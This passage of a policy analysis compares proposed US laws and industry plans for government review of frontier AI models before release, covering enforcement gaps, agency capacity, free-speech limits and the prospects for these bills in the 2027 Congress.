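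The Trump administration prefers companies to police themselves under the White House Accord. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". A reasonable argument for this approach is that a company's own staff can watch a model throughout training and stop work at once if something goes wrong. Companies can also update their promises much faster than Congress can amend a law, and officials get no new power to abuse. The main weakness is that a company decides for itself how seriously to take bad news about its own product.

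H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the voluntary approach into law. A June version posted by the House Science Committee (2026) provides for voluntary agreements under which the government could run classified or unclassified evaluations. Developers located in a "foreign adversary" could not sign these agreements.

### Four test cases

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same cases:

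- An American developer refuses to let the government test a frontier model and releases it.
- A Chinese developer publishes the weights of a frontier model.
- An American developer keeps its best model for its own researchers.
- Six models arrive on the same day at an agency with enough staff to test three at a time.

| Proposal | Developer refuses | Foreign open-weight release | Internal use only | Six models, staff for three |
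|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Release is illegal | Little practical effect | Probably no review | All six tested if the NSA extends its deadline; otherwise three may launch untested |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release is illegal | Illegal on paper, hard to enforce | Officials can demand the model | Unclear whether the other three may launch or must wait |
| FRONTIER Act | Release is legal unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | Duties on paper, hard to enforce | Outside evaluators can examine it, and the secretary can suspend its use | None has to wait for the agency |
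| Anthropic's draft bill | Release is legal unless a judge halts it | Little practical effect | Outside evaluators can probably examine it, and a judge may be able to halt its use | None has to wait for the agency |
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Release is legal | No effect unless the developer volunteers | No review | Three may launch untested |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | Release in the US is illegal | Illegal in the US, but people can still download it | No review | Three wait |
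| Senate negotiators' draft | The government could block a model it judged unsafe | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Self-policing and voluntary testing | Release is legal, though officials might use export controls | No effect | The company monitors itself | Three may launch untested |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft cover internal use surprisingly well, although neither requires a government test. Their evaluators review the developer as a whole, so they have access whether or not a model is being launched. The FRONTIER Act would also make large developers report risks from internal models, as California's SB 53 already does. But only very large developers would need a permanent evaluator. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI in three years, for example, would report on itself and have a yearly audit.

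The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also covers internal models, because a company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run. Kwon and Casper pointed out that officials would still need to know whom to ask. Officials could also get the model without being able to stop the company from using it.

What happens when the agency is overloaded depends on small details in the bills. Suppose six models reach the NSA on 1 March 2027, and it can test three at a time, with each test taking 30 days. It would finish three by 31 March and the other three by 30 April, the last day of the extended period. The extension is therefore just long enough for one such rush. If six new models arrived every 30 days, the NSA would fall behind, and half the models in each batch after the first could launch untested. A developer could try to avoid scrutiny by submitting its model when the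 NSA was busiest.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the three waiting developers would have joined the program and handed over everything officials requested. They could argue that they had complied and were free to launch. The Energy Department could reply that taking part means waiting for the results. The bill sets no deadline, so on that reading the wait could last indefinitely. The text doesn't clearly favor either reading.

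A legal ban may not deter a very large developer that is determined to refuse. For a company that takes in $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum fine would be only 1 per cent of revenue. However, a court could set a higher fine, and most large companies would be reluctant to break the law openly.

None of the proposals deals well with the foreign release, because an American ban could not remove copies from the internet. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices. That would protect the government but not the hospitals and companies that an attacker might target.

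H.R. 9363 could make this case slightly worse. Some Chinese developers might accept a test before release, since Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks over security concerns. The US government has good reason not to show them classified tests, but the bill would also rule out an agreement for unclassified ones.

### Would a compulsory wait cost the United States its lead?

CAISI's 2026 estimates put leading Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind American ones, depending on the model and the measure. A 60-day review would equal a quarter to half of that gap, which sounds like a lot to give up.

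The review would delay a launch, but the developer's researchers could keep working on the next model in the meantime. If every model launched 60 days late, the tenth would also be 60 days late, not 600, because the delays would not accumulate. Customers would still get every model two months later than they could have, which is a real drawback. Developers could also do some final preparations during the review. Gottheimer responds that his bill would help the country "win the race the right way", without saying how much delay he would accept.

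The objection is stronger for urgent repairs. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of Fable 5's suspension. If the Commerce Department's regulations treated such a fix as a substantial modification, users might have to do without the model, or rely on the weaker safeguard, for another month or two. The department could exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards, but someone would have to check that a change did nothing else.

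Regulations can also fall behind the technology. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after officials published it.

### Would review favor the largest companies?

Lawyers, evaluators and a month's delay are a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. The drafters have mostly dealt with this by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties, but those developers could also produce dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that had spent $900 million on AI in three years could train a model above the computing threshold and have to do little more than publish a report and give notice of serious incidents.

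Large companies could also gain by influencing the tests their competitors must pass. This concern applies mainly to Hassabis's proposed body, because the leading developers would fund it and have representatives on its board. An independent majority on the board would help, but the body would still depend on those companies for money. Tom Wheeler, the former Federal Communications Commission chair, warns that a process limited to companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover to appear to be doing something".

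Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, says that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Their agreement may mean that the rules are sensible, or that the rules would cost the leading companies very little.

### Could officials misuse a power to block models?

After the suspension of Fable 5, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the export-control order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that "becomes inconvenient". A new power to block releases could be misused in the same way, so it matters who has to go to court and when.

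Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until the government convinced a judge to block it. That protects developers well, but even a few days in court could be too long if a company was about to publish dangerous weights. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act first, without notice if the danger was too imminent. The secretary would have to give reasons, set conditions for lifting the order and send a copy to Congress. This seems a better balance for real emergencies, although a 45-day provisional order could still badly damage a company that had done nothing wrong.

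Misuse could be harder to detect under the American AI Security Act because the NSA works largely in secret. Outsiders might never learn whether it had given one company stricter recommendations than another.

A new law would also do little good if officials could bypass it by using existing powers such as export controls. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan would leave those controls as they are. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still cite another reason, such as possible use by a foreign military. Anthropic's draft seems to do more to prevent this, since it would bar every other agency from suspending a model.

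### Who would do the testing?

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is small for a body that might have to test every frontier model. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. Authorization only sets a limit, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes no new funding. The NSA has far more resources than CAISI, but it would probably have to bring in biologists and chemists from elsewhere.

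Private evaluators could do much of the work. Gottheimer says they can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about classified cyber tests, but an evaluator wouldn't need a clearance to check whether a company had followed its own safety plan.

A bigger problem is that the developer would choose and pay its evaluator. Boeing's authorized representatives worked under a similar conflict of interest, and some of them kept their concerns from the FAA. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This is a useful protection because an evaluator with several clients would risk its whole business by being lenient with one of them.

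### Free speech and open-weight models

A rule that requires permission before release might violate the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it occurs. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. A federal district court agreed that his code was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

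Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. People read algorithms to learn how something works, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a reader. Even if weights count as speech, they expect courts to allow a licensing system for models, as long as the system has proper procedural safeguards. They think Congress would have to pass a law first, a view also found in Just Security.

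A 1965 Supreme Court case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, shows what those safeguards might be. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have approved the film, but Freedman still won. The Court held that a censor must quickly either grant a license or go to court and prove its case there, and that the court must rule promptly.

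Anthropic's draft fits these conditions closely, because the government would have to win in court before it could stop a release. The American AI Security Act at least limits the wait to 60 days. A system without a deadline would be harder to defend, which could be a problem for Hassabis's compulsory stage and for the stricter reading of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

Open-weight developers also have practical complaints. Many give their models away, so they may have little income to pay for a review, and they can't control what others do with the weights. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats publishing the weights as deployment and anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer. A university that adapted a large downloaded model could therefore face the same minimum fine as the company that trained it.

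Review before release is worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can fix a mistake afterward. The FRONTIER Act reflects this by requiring a new risk assessment before a developer releases the weights of an existing model. Lawmakers could spare universities this duty by applying it only to whoever first publishes the weights, but that would miss someone who later made the model much more dangerous.

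### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

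Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The July version would have overridden much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Her new version would override only weaker state rules. It would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, Broadband Breakfast reports. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, has proposed that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*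 (2026).

President Trump can veto any of these bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, which shows some interest but is far short of 31. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a compulsory review probably needs his agreement.

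Even a law the president signed would depend on his officials to carry it out. A commerce secretary who opposed regulation could decline to issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, and the NSA could let its deadlines under the American AI Security Act pass. The FRONTIER Act's audit and reporting duties would be harder to neglect, because state attorneys general could also enforce them.
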